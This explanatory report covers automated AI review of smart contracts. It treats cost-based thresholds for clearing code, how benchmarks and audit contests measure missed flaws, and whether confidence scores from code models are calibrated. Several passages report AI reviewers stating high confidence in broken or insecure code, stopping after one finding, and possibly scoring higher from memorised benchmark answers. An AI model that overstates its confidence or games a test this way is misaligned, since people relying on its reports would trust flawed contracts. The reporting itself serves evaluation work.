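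Training can change this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces an earlier failure to a common training method, which compares several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by the spread within the group. If the group contains only two kinds of outcome, such as right and wrong answers, the division cancels out the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The researchers removed the division and shrank the rewards at high targets to keep training stable. As the target accuracy in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

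That is still short of 90%. Their larger model missed its targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points when all questions were pooled, but by 37 points on one set of obscure factual questions. The second figure matters more to a team reviewing an unusual contract.

These tests used questions with known answers rather than code, and the largest commercial models in them date from 2025, so newer reviewers may do better. The gap in stakes is a more serious limitation. He and colleagues trained on targets up to 90% and tested up to 95%, which corresponds to a penalty of 19. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with a fixed penalty of 20, it learned to abstain on everything. None of these studies tested a penalty close to 7,999. For clearing a valuable contract, it is safer to get a probability from the reviewer and have ordinary software compare it with the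 threshold.

### Probabilities close to zero

Software can apply a 0.0125% threshold exactly, but the reviewer may not be able to estimate a probability that precisely. He et al. found that a model trained to state its confidence used only multiples of 0.1. A reviewer like that could report a 0% or a 10% chance of a flaw but nothing in between, so the threshold would work only if fewer than one in 8,000 of the cases it rated 0% were flawed. In the earlier invented table of 1,000 contracts, 1.4% of the contracts in which the reviewer found nothing were flawed, more than 100 times that rate.

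A probability that is accurate in testing can also be wrong in use. Suppose developers tune a reviewer on a collection in which half the contracts are flawed, and it gives a new contract a 1% chance of a flaw. If only 5% of contracts in use are flawed, Elkan's correction for a changed base rate lowers the figure to about 0.05%. The correction assumes that flawed contracts in use resemble the flawed ones in the collection, and that sound contracts resemble the sound ones, which is often untrue. When Moon adjusted models' confidence using one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another set, the models did worse than if they had always abstained.

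When scores rank cases correctly but are wrong as probabilities, Elkan suggests the partial remedy of finding by experiment the score at which the true frequency crosses the threshold. Calibration tests can check whether a reviewer's scores are real probabilities, but at one in 8,000 they need a very large number of contracts whose flaws are already known.

The two possible mistakes near this threshold have very different costs. If the true chance of a flaw is 0.1% but the reviewer estimates 0.01%, it clears the contract at an expected cost of $8,000 instead of paying $1,000 for an expert, which wastes $7,000. If the true chance is 0.01% but the reviewer estimates 0.1%, it pays $1,000 for an expert when clearing the contract would have had an expected cost of $800, which wastes $200.

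A reviewer that is unsure of the probability should use its average estimate. If it is 90% sure that the chance is 0.005% but allows a 10% possibility that it is 1%, the average is about 0.1%, and the contract goes to the expert. Few automated reviewers could justify clearing an $8 million contract alone, so they should pay the $1,000 for the expert rather than raise the threshold to a number they can more easily produce.

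### Flaws of different severity

The $8 million figure is based on a flaw that could empty the contract, and many flaws do far less damage. A single threshold based on the worst case would send trivial problems to the expert, while one based on the average flaw would let some disastrous ones through.

But the theory doesn't require a single threshold. In Elkan's card-payment example, the bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $5,000 payment if the chance is above 2.3%.

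A contract reviewer can do the same by multiplying each suspected flaw's probability by its cost. A 15% chance of a rounding error that could lose $500 has an expected cost of $75, too little to justify an expert. A 0.02% chance of a flaw that drains the whole contract is 750 times less likely, but its expected cost is $1,600, so it should go to an expert. To decide whether to clear the contract, the reviewer adds up the expected costs of all the suspected flaws and compares the total with E.

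Severity, however, is now an estimate too. Elkan (2001) noted in a message to the newsletter *KDnuggets* that costs and probabilities are both unknown for new cases, so a system has to learn to estimate both. An estimate of M that is ten times too low makes the clearing threshold ten times too high. A reviewer that recognises a flaw but underestimates the damage can therefore do as much harm as one that doubts the flaw exists.

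### Losses that ruin someone

A reviewer that clears a contract exactly at the threshold saves $1,000 for certain and accepts a one-in-8,000 chance of losing $8 million, which also averages $1,000. An insurer with large reserves and thousands of contracts can treat these as equal, because its gains and losses will roughly balance. But a small company can't, because if it clears 8,000 such contracts, it has a 63% chance of at least one loss, and if the first loss bankrupts it, its savings on the other contracts won't keep it in business. Critics of expected cost conclude that the company should first keep its chance of ruin below some limit and only then try to save money.

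One reply is that the calculation is sound but M is too low. Elkan notes that costs don't have to be monetary, and gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples. If the owners think bankruptcy is as bad as losing $80 million, they can set M to that amount, which lowers the clearing threshold to 0.00125%.

Economists often make this adjustment with a logarithmic scale, on which each further dollar lost counts for more than the last. For a company worth $10 million, losing $8 million then counts as ln(10/2), or 1.61, and the $1,000 fee counts as about 0.0001. Dividing the fee's value by the loss's value gives a clearing threshold of about 0.0062%, about half of what it was. For a company worth $8.01 million, which would have only $10,000 left after the loss, the threshold is about 0.0019%.

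If the loss would take everything, the logarithm is infinite and no chance of a flaw is small enough to clear the contract. An absolute ban on ruin would stop the company from ever releasing a contract, because experts miss flaws too. Releasing anything means accepting some probability of ruin, and that puts a price on it. If an expert review costs $1,000, refusing to clear any contract with more than a one in 100,000 chance of a flaw amounts to valuing a miss at $100 million.

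Another option is to cap the error rate without putting a value on the harm. Heng and Soh derive their abstention rule from such a cap on one kind of error. Franc and colleagues study a cap on the average loss from errors among the cases that get a verdict, and prove that the best strategy has the same form as Chow's, which gives a verdict when its expected loss is below some threshold and abstains above it. Both approaches can therefore use the same kind of reviewer and differ only in the threshold. But a cap on an average limits how often losses happen over many cases, so it does not protect a company that can't survive a single loss.

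The threshold also depends on whose losses M includes. A team that has put $50,000 of its own money into the contract, and would not have to cover anyone else's losses, may set M at $50,000. It would then clear the contract if the chance of a serious flaw were below 2%, a threshold 160 times looser than the one that counts the full $8 million. Fear of bankruptcy makes a company more careful only with losses it would bear itself. When strangers supply most of the deposits, leaving their losses out of M changes the threshold far more than switching from dollars to a logarithmic scale.

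## Measuring how many flaws the reviewer misses

The thresholds in the last section depended on how many flaws the expert misses, and a team needs the same figure for its automated reviewer. False alarms are fairly simple to count because someone can check each report, but a missed flaw produces no report to check. The usual solution is to run the reviewer on code whose flaws are known from another source and count how many it finds.

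For smart contracts, much of this data comes from audit contests, which are time-limited public competitions where many reviewers search the same code and earn money for valid findings.

### How audit contests label flaws

A contestant submits a report that identifies the root cause of a flaw and shows what harm it could do. A judge then reads the reports and any comments from the team that wrote the code. Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, the rules of one large contest platform, require the judge to decide whether each report is valid and of sufficient quality, how severe the flaw is, and whether the report duplicates another. The team and certified contestants then have 48 hours to object, after which the decision is final.

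Some rejected reports describe real flaws. Code4rena's judges can reject a true report because it adds nothing useful, badly exaggerates the severity or concerns code outside the agreed scope. Sherlock, a rival platform, excludes whole categories under its *Criteria for Issue Validity*, including most mistakes by a project's own administrators and problems that would appear only after some future change. Some of these problems could still cost depositors money if the contract is permanent.

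Severity depends mainly on the possible loss. Sherlock generally rates a flaw as high if it directly causes users to lose more than 1% and more than $10 of their money, without extensive outside conditions. Medium flaws need particular conditions or cause smaller losses, down to 0.01%. A 0.01% loss that an attacker can repeat indefinitely counts as a total loss, so the rating of the savings contract's rounding step could depend on whether someone can repeat the withdrawal. Judges ignore the likelihood of an attack, so a contest label helps a team estimate how much a missed flaw could cost, but not how likely someone is to exploit it.

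Judges also group duplicates, which affects recall. On Code4rena, two reports describe the same finding if fixing one root cause would stop both attacks. Sherlock may merge the same mistake across several contracts. If the same mistake appears in five places and the reviewer reports it once, the reviewer's recall is 100% with merging and 20% without. Counting duplicates separately can greatly inflate the total. The security company Zellic describes a sales presentation that claimed 248 high-severity findings from a contest with $60,000 in prizes, or about one for every 12 lines of code.

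### Human precision in the Fusaka contest

Fusaka was a 2025 upgrade to the software that runs Ethereum. Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka $2,000,000 Audit Contest!* (2025) invited researchers to compete for money by searching the code for four weeks before the upgrade took effect, with extra points for flaws reported in the first two weeks. *SPECA* (Kamba and Sannai, 2026) reports that contestants made 366 submissions covering 11 programs, and that judges accepted 101 as valid, a precision of 27.6%.

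Most of the valid reports were also minor. Sherlock, which ran the contest, counts 99 valid findings, of which 85 were "informational", a label for improvements with no direct effect on security. Of the other 14, four were rated high, two medium and eight low. Kamba and Sannai count 15 findings rated low or above, including five high. On either count, about 4% of submissions led to a finding at that level.

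The 27.6% figure is rough. Kamba and Sannai describe the 101 both as submissions and as issues, and if judges had already merged duplicates, more than 101 submissions were correct. The figure also includes 54 submissions that Kamba and Sannai made themselves with an AI system, 17 of which were valid. Leaving these out gives 84 of 312, or 27%, though other contestants may have used AI too.

Whether a report counts as invalid can depend heavily on the contest's rules. Of the team's 37 rejected reports, only five rested on faulty analysis of the code. Another 21 assumed that an attacker could control a component the contest treated as trusted, eight described known or already reported problems, and three were out of scope. The team's precision was slightly above average, with 17 of 54 reports accepted, but the team found none of the contest's seven high- and medium-severity flaws.

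Most contestants probably also found only a small share of the flaws that the crowd found together. After the contest, Kamba and Sannai tested an improved version of their system on 11 flaws, rated low or above, in one group of the programs. It found three, which they say beat 49 of 51 contestants. Many contestants, however, may have examined just one or two programs.

Precision also depends on how many flaws are left to find. Sherlock's *A Model Codebase* (2026) describes a contest on code that had already been through several audits. Hundreds of researchers made more than 2,000 submissions, and none was a valid medium- or high-severity flaw. By contrast, Sherlock's most accurate contestant of 2025 had 85% of submissions accepted across the year's contests. Even an excellent reviewer will have low precision on code with almost no flaws, so precision in one contest is a poor guide to precision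 in the next.

### EVMbench and its rising scores

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a test for AI agents. The test launched in February 2026 with 120 high-severity flaws from 40 audits, most of them Code4rena contests, though OpenAI now gives the number of flaws as 117. In the detection part, an agent searches a project's code and writes a report, and a second AI model checks the report for each known flaw. According to Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026), a match must describe the same underlying flaw in the same code path, and the same fix must remove it. The agent's score is its recall, the share of known flaws it finds.

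Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result at launch, 45.6%, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*. Agents may have missed some flaws by stopping too soon, since OpenAI observed that they sometimes quit after finding one problem instead of searching all the code.

OpenAI also scores agents by how much prize money the flaws they found earned in the original contests. This gives some flaws more weight than others, but prize money is a poor measure of harm. On Code4rena, people who report the same flaw share the award, so each person's payment depends partly on how many others reported it.

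Companies soon reported higher recall for their own products. Dria's *Zero Solidity Specialization, #1 on EVMBench* gives 64.2% for its agent, Kai, and Nethermind reported 67% for AuditAgent in April 2026. Gao and colleagues measured 81% recall for Codex with GPT-5.5, also on 120 known flaws, apparently the same ones.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, checked how much such scores depend on the test conditions. The researchers, from the security company BlockSec and Zhejiang University, tested 26 configurations. Each combined a model with a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) and, in some cases, a setting for how long the model should reason. Claude Opus 4.6 again came first, finding 57 of 120 flaws (47.5%). The other 25 configurations found between 16.7% and 37.5%.

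In five of six comparisons, a given model found more flaws with an open-source scaffold than with an AI company's, by up to five percentage points. More reasoning didn't reliably help. In OpenAI's scaffold, GPT-5.3-Codex found 33 flaws at its low reasoning setting and 27 at its high one.

Peng and colleagues conclude that model rankings are unstable, but some of the changes in rank may be due to chance because they ran most configurations only once. For a recall of 30% measured on 120 flaws, the typical sampling error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 120), or about four percentage points. A five-point gap between two reviewers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

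### Testing on attacks newer than the models

Peng and colleagues also assembled 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, too late for any of the tested models to have learned about them in training. In each case, an attacker had used a single flaw to steal money. Of the eight configurations tested, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding the flaw in 13 of 20 graded cases, or 65%. GPT-5.3-Codex at its high setting found 13 of 22, or 59%. If Claude missed the flaw in its two ungraded cases, the models tied at 13 of 22.

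Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on both the contest flaws and the attacks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools fell from second on the contest flaws to last on the attacks, with 30%. Peng and colleagues also cite GLM-5's rise from 25th to 7th, but the attack ranking had only eight places, so GLM-5 was second from last both times.

Most of the eight configurations did better on the attacks than on the contest flaws, even though they couldn't have memorised the answers. The most likely explanation is that the attacks involved easier flaws, since somebody had already found and used each one. All or nearly all the configurations caught the flaws in six of the 22 attacks, which had fairly simple causes, such as a multiplication that could overflow. Every configuration missed the flaw in another four, so running all eight would not have helped with those. The hardest cases typically depended on how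 several contracts interacted.

A set of real attacks is in one way the most relevant test for a team with deposits to protect, because it contains only flaws that attackers have exploited. But 22 cases is a small sample, and it excludes flaws that attackers will find later, which a permanent contract also has to withstand.

### Dedaub's repeat of eight audits

*AI Smart Contract Audit* (Mansouri, November 2026) describes a test based on professional audits instead of contests. The security company Dedaub took eight audits it had already completed and had AI agents review the same code without seeing the reports. Six of the projects were written in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, one was written in Move, and one was for the TON blockchain. The projects ranged from a few hundred lines of code to over 12,000. Dedaub had originally assigned two to four auditors to each project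 for 4 to 30 working days.

Dedaub's reports listed 61 serious flaws (rated medium or above). The agents ranged from a leading model with one short prompt to long pipelines that mapped the project, searched for flaws in parallel and tried to prove each one. An AI system matched the agents' findings to the reports. Staff then sorted through each agent's ten most severe findings per audit and checked by hand anything rated medium or above.

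Dedaub ran the test in June 2026 and again about four months later with newer models. On the six Solidity audits, which contained 22 of the serious flaws, the median agent's recall rose from 23% to 45%, so it still missed more than half. The share that at least one agent found rose from 59% to 73%, but a team would have to run every agent and read all the reports to reach that figure.

Better models accounted for most of the improvement. By the second run, a single prompt to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra beat every pipeline from June. Pipelines still helped. The best purpose-built agent found 60% of the Solidity flaws, compared with 45% for a plain model. The heaviest pipeline scored highest, but Dedaub had repeated it on only four of the six Solidity audits. The pipeline cost about $756 per 10,000 lines, while a single prompt cost $13 to $22. If cost rises in proportion to length, the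 pipeline would review a 300-line savings contract for about $23, far less than the $1,000 expert.

Across all eight audits, the agents together found 32 of the 61 flaws.

| Severity | Flaws in Dedaub's reports | Found by at least one agent | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| High | 14 | 11 | 79% |
| Medium | 39 | 15 | 38% |
| Total | 61 | 32 | 52% |

Mansouri concludes that AI catches "loud" bugs and misses subtle ones, especially in business logic and accounting. The difference between severities is large, but the Move audit affects it heavily. That audit contained 28 of the 61 flaws, and the agents found only nine of them, up from three in June. On the other seven audits they found 23 of 33, or 70%. Of the 29 flaws that no agent found, 19 were in the Move code, so unfamiliarity with the language may explain part of the apparent effect of severity.

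The table is still worrying for a team that can't patch its code, because every agent missed two of the eight critical flaws.

The agents also found 16 serious flaws that Dedaub's auditors had missed, two of high severity and 14 of medium severity. The auditors had found 61 of at least 77 serious flaws, a recall of 79% at most. Together, the agents found 48 of the 77, or 62%. Dedaub did the original audits before it used AI in its work, so the test doesn't measure what people and AI can find together.

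Dedaub sells audits, so it has a commercial reason to conclude that AI can't yet replace them, though it also published evidence of its own auditors' mistakes. The test was small, and each agent ran only once.

### Flaws without labels, and labels without flaws

Recall can be measured only on known flaws, and as those 16 extra flaws illustrate, nobody knows how many others the code contains. The unknown flaws are probably harder to find than the known ones, so true recall is probably lower than the figures in this section.

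Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate an animal population from two incomplete counts. Their capture-recapture method uses the overlap between the counts. If people and AI found flaws independently, and all flaws were equally easy to find, the estimated total would be

total flaws ≈ (found by people × found by AI) / found by both

For example, Dedaub's numbers give an estimate of 61 × 48 / 32, or about 92 serious flaws, roughly 15 of which neither the auditors nor the agents found. The auditors' recall would then be about 67%, and the agents' about 52%. Both recall figures are probably too high, because people and AI both tend to find the obvious flaws, which makes the overlap larger and the estimated total too small.

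Even a very large group of reviewers can miss serious flaws. The Fusaka contest drew more than 510 participants, yet a later version of Kamba and Sannai's system found a serious cryptographic flaw that none of the accepted findings described. *Beyond Code Reasoning* (Kamba, Murakami and Sannai, 2026) reports that the system also found three other bugs that developers have since fixed. It found eight of the 15 known flaws rated low or above automatically and all 15 with expert help, but the researchers ran it after the answers were known.

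Flaws that only one person finds are another warning sign. Sherlock says more than 400 researchers compete in every contest, yet one contestant made 30 such discoveries in 2025. Each of those flaws would have stayed unlabelled if that person had not competed.

Some labels are also wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed part of EVMbench and concluded that at least four of its high-severity flaws don't exist. One supposed flaw depended on a subtraction wrapping around to a huge number when the result falls below zero, but the version of Solidity in use cancels the transaction instead. A reviewer would score higher by reporting these four flaws than by correctly ignoring them.

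Four bad labels among 120 have a modest effect on measured recall. A reviewer credited with finding 60 of the 120 flaws has a recall of 50%. Removing the four bad labels raises that to 52% if the reviewer reported none of them and lowers it to 48% if it reported all of them. But OpenZeppelin examined only audits dated after August 2025, a small part of the set, so the rest may contain more errors.

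The AI judge can also make mistakes. Peng and colleagues tested three judge models on altered copies of the original audit reports. All three accepted all 120 findings that were slightly reworded but still described the right flaw. Of the 120 findings that were changed to be wrong, each model accepted between one and three. This suggests that the judge adds little error, although real agents' reports may be vaguer than the altered copies.

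### Models that may have seen the answers

OpenZeppelin checked only the later audits because their findings were less likely to be in the models' training data. About 36 of EVMbench's 40 projects date from before August 2025. OpenZeppelin says the training data ends in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, so both models were probably trained on some of the contest reports that supply the answers.

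EVMbench blocks internet access, which stops an agent from looking up the answers but doesn't remove any answers the model memorized in training. Its files also include a marker string that developers can use to filter them out of future training data. The marker doesn't filter out the original contest reports, which were public long before EVMbench existed.

Nobody has shown how much memorisation raises the scores. Peng and colleagues offer no direct evidence of it, and the better results on recent attacks don't rule it out because those flaws were probably easier. The problem is likely to grow as newer models train on more recent material, including articles that discuss EVMbench's flaws in detail. Part of the rise from 45.6% to 67% or more could therefore come from training on the answers. Dedaub's audits were also old, so the same could be true of its results if the reports were public.

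One remedy is to keep replacing the test. *ScaBench*, an open set of flaws from recent Code4rena, Cantina and Sherlock audits, regularly adds new data for this reason. A company can also use private audits that no model has seen, but then outsiders can't check the labels.

### Counting false alarms as well as misses

EVMbench has no penalty for false alarms, so a reviewer that listed every conceivable problem in every function could score very well and be almost useless. Nethermind's *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that AuditAgent produced 798 findings on EVMbench's 40 projects, even after a filter had removed many others and lowered recall somewhat. Recall was 67%, so the findings included about 80 of the 120 known flaws. EVMbench contains only selected high-severity flaws, so many of the other findings could be real flaws of lower severity rather than false alarms.

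ScaBench addresses this by including the complete set of findings from each contest. Nethermind supplied the scoring method, which compares every reported finding with every known one. An exact match must identify the right contract and function, the core problem and its consequences. A finding that gets everything right except the consequences is a partial match, which Nethermind records separately and doesn't count as a hit. A reported finding that matches no known one is a false alarm. To reduce random errors, the scoring tool runs an AI judge twice, and a third time to break the tie if the first two verdicts differ.

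ScaBench can therefore measure precision as well as recall, but it still counts a real flaw as a false alarm if the original reviewers missed it. Dedaub's test indicates the size of this error. Of each agent's ten most severe findings per audit, an average of 4.5 matched the human report and 1.1 were serious flaws that the auditors had missed. Counting only the findings that matched the report would give a precision of 45%, although at least 56% were real.

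Nethermind's scoring also allows it to report F1, a common way to combine precision P and recall R in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 treats recall and precision as equally important. A reviewer with 90% recall and 30% precision has an F1 of 45%, and so does one with 30% recall and 90% precision. For a permanent contract that holds millions of dollars, the first reviewer is usually much more useful.

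Gulamov, in *CTFBench*, keeps the two errors apart and avoids most of the labelling problem by planting the flaws. Each test contract is small and contains exactly one deliberate flaw. A separate set of contracts is meant to contain none, so every warning about them counts as a false alarm. CTFBench reports two numbers:

detection rate = planted flaws found / planted flaws

overreporting index = false alarms on clean contracts / lines of clean code

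An AI judge scores each report three times, and CTFBench averages the results. Gulamov plots each reviewer on a chart of the two measures. If one reviewer finds more flaws and raises fewer false alarms than another, it is better. Otherwise, the choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Suppose reviewer A finds 90% of flaws and raises one false alarm per 100 lines, while reviewer B finds 60% and raises one per 1,000 lines. On a 1,000-line contract, A raises nine more false alarms than B. The extra false alarms cost $36,000 at the earlier price of $4,000 each. If the contract has a 5% chance of containing one serious flaw, A is 1.5 percentage points more likely to prevent a loss. That is worth $120,000 if a miss costs $8 million, and $12,000 if it costs $800,000. The two reviewers are equally good when a miss costs $2.4 million.

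The calculation assumes that the detection rate holds for the contract under review, and CTFBench gives weaker support for that assumption. A planted flaw in a small contract is probably easier to find than a natural one that depends on several contracts. It is also hard to be sure that the clean contracts have no flaws. CTFBench is therefore better suited to comparing reviewers than to predicting how many flaws one of them will miss in a real project.

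## Testing whether confidence scores can be trusted

To apply a threshold, a team needs the reviewer's recall and, for each verdict, a score that is a real estimate of the chance of a flaw. A reviewer may have good grounds for rating a contract's chance of a flaw at 0.01%, or the figure may only look precise.

### Where a score comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. The simplest confidence score is the average of these probabilities across the answer, but it works poorly for code because most tokens are routine and a single wrong one can ruin the result. If a 200-token fix has 199 tokens at 99% and one at 30%, the average is still almost 99%. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five such scores on 14 models that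 repaired or revised code, and found that the lowest single token probability worked best.

A team can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works even with hosted models whose token probabilities aren't available. Moon combined the two approaches by asking a model, in a fresh conversation, to reply with one letter if an earlier answer was right and another if it was wrong. The score was the probability of the letter for "right".

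Confidence scores can also come from agreement across repeated runs. *Decoupled Smart Contract Audits* (2026) describes a small model that reads each contract with five different prompts. Its confidence is the share of the five runs that give the final verdict. For a yes-or-no verdict, the only possible scores are 60%, 80% and 100%, which is far too coarse for a clearing threshold of 0.0125%.

Finally, a second model can rate the first one's work. In *RuleForge* (2026), a system that writes rules for detecting web vulnerabilities, a second model separately estimates how likely a rule is to miss real cases and how likely it is to flag harmless ones, and the system combines the two estimates into one score. In a test on 100 examples, a randomly chosen good rule scored higher than a randomly chosen bad one about 75% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.75), compared with 50% for random guessing.

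### Calibration and ranking

The table below uses invented numbers for a reviewer that gives 100 verdicts, each with a stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Actual accuracy | Gap | Accuracy if the team accepts this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 10 points | 85% |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points | 74% |
| 70% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20 points | 69% |
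| 60% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 20 points | 66% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin, and weight it by the bin's share of the verdicts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and n is the total. The table gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 20, or 16 percentage points.

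The accuracy-rejection curve measures how well the score separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It plots the accuracy of the remaining verdicts as the reviewer abstains on more of the lowest-scoring ones. In the table, accuracy rises from 66% with no abstentions to 74% when the reviewer drops the bottom 30 verdicts and 85% when it drops the bottom 60. The area under the curve is its average height, here about 0.79. An uninformative score would give a flat line at 66% and an area of 0.66.

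Suppose the team relabels the four confidence levels as 85%, 60%, 50% and 40% to match the actual accuracy. ECE falls to zero, but a reviewer with 70% coverage still accepts the same 70 verdicts, 18 of which are wrong. Any strictly increasing rescaling f leaves the top 70% of cases unchanged, because f(s_i) > f(s_j) whenever s_i > s_j.

Rescaling does matter if the team keeps a fixed threshold. At 75%, the reviewer in the table would accept 70 verdicts before rescaling and only 40 after. Rescaling is therefore worthwhile for a team with a cost-based threshold, but it doesn't make the reviewer better at telling sound code from flawed code.

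*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar et al., 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that states 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, yet anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every failure. The paper splits a score's average squared error into three parts: randomness in the outcome, information that the score leaves out, and the mismatch between the score and how often answers with that score are right. Rescaling the scores can reduce only the mismatch, so it would not help this model.

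ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins. If 50 verdicts at 62% confidence are right 68% of the time, and another 50 at 68% are right 62% of the time, a single bin from 60% to 70% shows no error, while narrower bins show a gap of six points. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

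### Tests on small code models

In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested both properties on seven code models. They fine-tuned each model on two separate tasks, classifying C functions from two open-source projects as vulnerable or clean, and predicting what kind of defect a program had. They calculated 13 uncertainty signals, such as the highest label probability, the entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels) and the disagreement between repeated runs.

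They rescaled each signal in three ways, using labelled examples kept out of the final test. Temperature scaling divides every score by one constant. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression usually reduced calibration error sharply but barely changed which predictions a reviewer would accept. On vulnerability detection, for example, isotonic regression cut CodeBERT's expected calibration error (ECE) from 12.9% to 2.2%, while the area under its accuracy-rejection curve stayed near 0.754. That is higher than CodeBERT's 63% accuracy when it answered everything, so its confidence score did help separate correct predictions from wrong ones, though rescaling did not improve that separation.

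A weaker signal can still have a low ECE, so a team that picks its signal by ECE could easily choose the wrong one. On defect prediction, isotonic regression reduced the ECE of a signal called mutual information from as high as 72% to below 1%. But the area under its curve was only 0.77 to 0.84, compared with 0.92 to 0.93 for the best signals.

Isotonic regression can also create ties, because every case on the same step gets the same score. If the threshold falls within a large step, the choice of which of its cases to accept becomes arbitrary. Such ties are the only way these methods can change which cases are accepted, and they make the selection worse.

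These models are small, with at most seven billion parameters, and they were only 60% to 64% accurate at detecting vulnerabilities, compared with about 54% for always guessing the more common label. The measured errors may not apply to larger models, though the argument about order applies to a model of any size.

*ObliVul* (2026) reports a small vulnerability detector whose raw scores already roughly matched the actual share of vulnerable functions, so rescaling made only minor corrections. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), rescaling greatly improved the models' Brier scores, but the rescaled probabilities were hardly more useful than giving every program the average pass rate.

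### Tests on frontier models

Larger models show the same split between calibration and ranking. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of each model then read the finished patch and, without running any tests, estimated the chance that it worked.

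| Model | Average estimate | Patches that worked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three were badly overconfident, and their rankings were close to chance. Platt scaling cut GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but the model could still hardly tell a working patch from a broken one.

Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate helped more. It lowered overconfidence in all three and raised Claude's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, although with only 100 tasks that gain could be due to chance. The instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount, which simple rescaling could have done with less computation.

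Agreement between models was also a poor guide to whether their predictions were right. When the three models predicted success or failure before anyone had written a patch, they all agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were right.

In mathematics, one model's confidence scores were far too high but still ranked problems usefully. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested a frontier model's estimates of its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures. The estimates averaged 62%, but the model resolved only 10% of the conjectures. Its ranking had an AUROC of 0.71. It solved three of the eight problems that it rated between 80% and 89%, but only two of the 42 that it rated between 50% and 59%. Rescaling would be worthwhile for this model because it could lower the inflated scores while preserving their ranking.

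Some frontier models state sensible probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

Two models can also state similar confidence but differ in accuracy. In a chart-reading quiz from Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. A team that changes the model behind its reviewer therefore has to test the confidence scores again.

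Confidence scores probably need retesting when the work gets harder. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks. The strongest model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the weakest by 38. On a harder set of tasks, every model's overconfidence grew by two or three points.

These tests cover patches, proofs, trivia, charts and command-line work. Of these tasks, judging whether a patch works is closest to contract review, but a patch can pass every functional test and still contain a security flaw.

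### Confidence in insecure code

In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 short programs for 100 security-sensitive tasks. They ran functional tests and attempted exploits against each program, then compared the results with the models' confidence that the code was secure.

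Calibration depended heavily on how the score was produced. Scores based on token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.80, since a model can assign high probability to every token in an insecure program. Stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE between 0.25 and 0.48. A score based on 20 samples per task had an ECE near zero, but only because the researchers calculated it from the share of samples that passed the security tests, and a reviewer with those results would not need a confidence score.

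The researchers also measured "False Trust", the share of all outputs that were insecure even though the model was at least 80% confident in them. It was far higher when the models had to fix a vulnerability in a real repository with many files.

| Model | False Trust, short programs | False Trust, whole repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.6% | 70.1% |
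| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 9.0% | 73.9% |

Another analysis in the same paper puts GPT-4o-mini's figure for short programs at about 34%, which would still leave a large increase.

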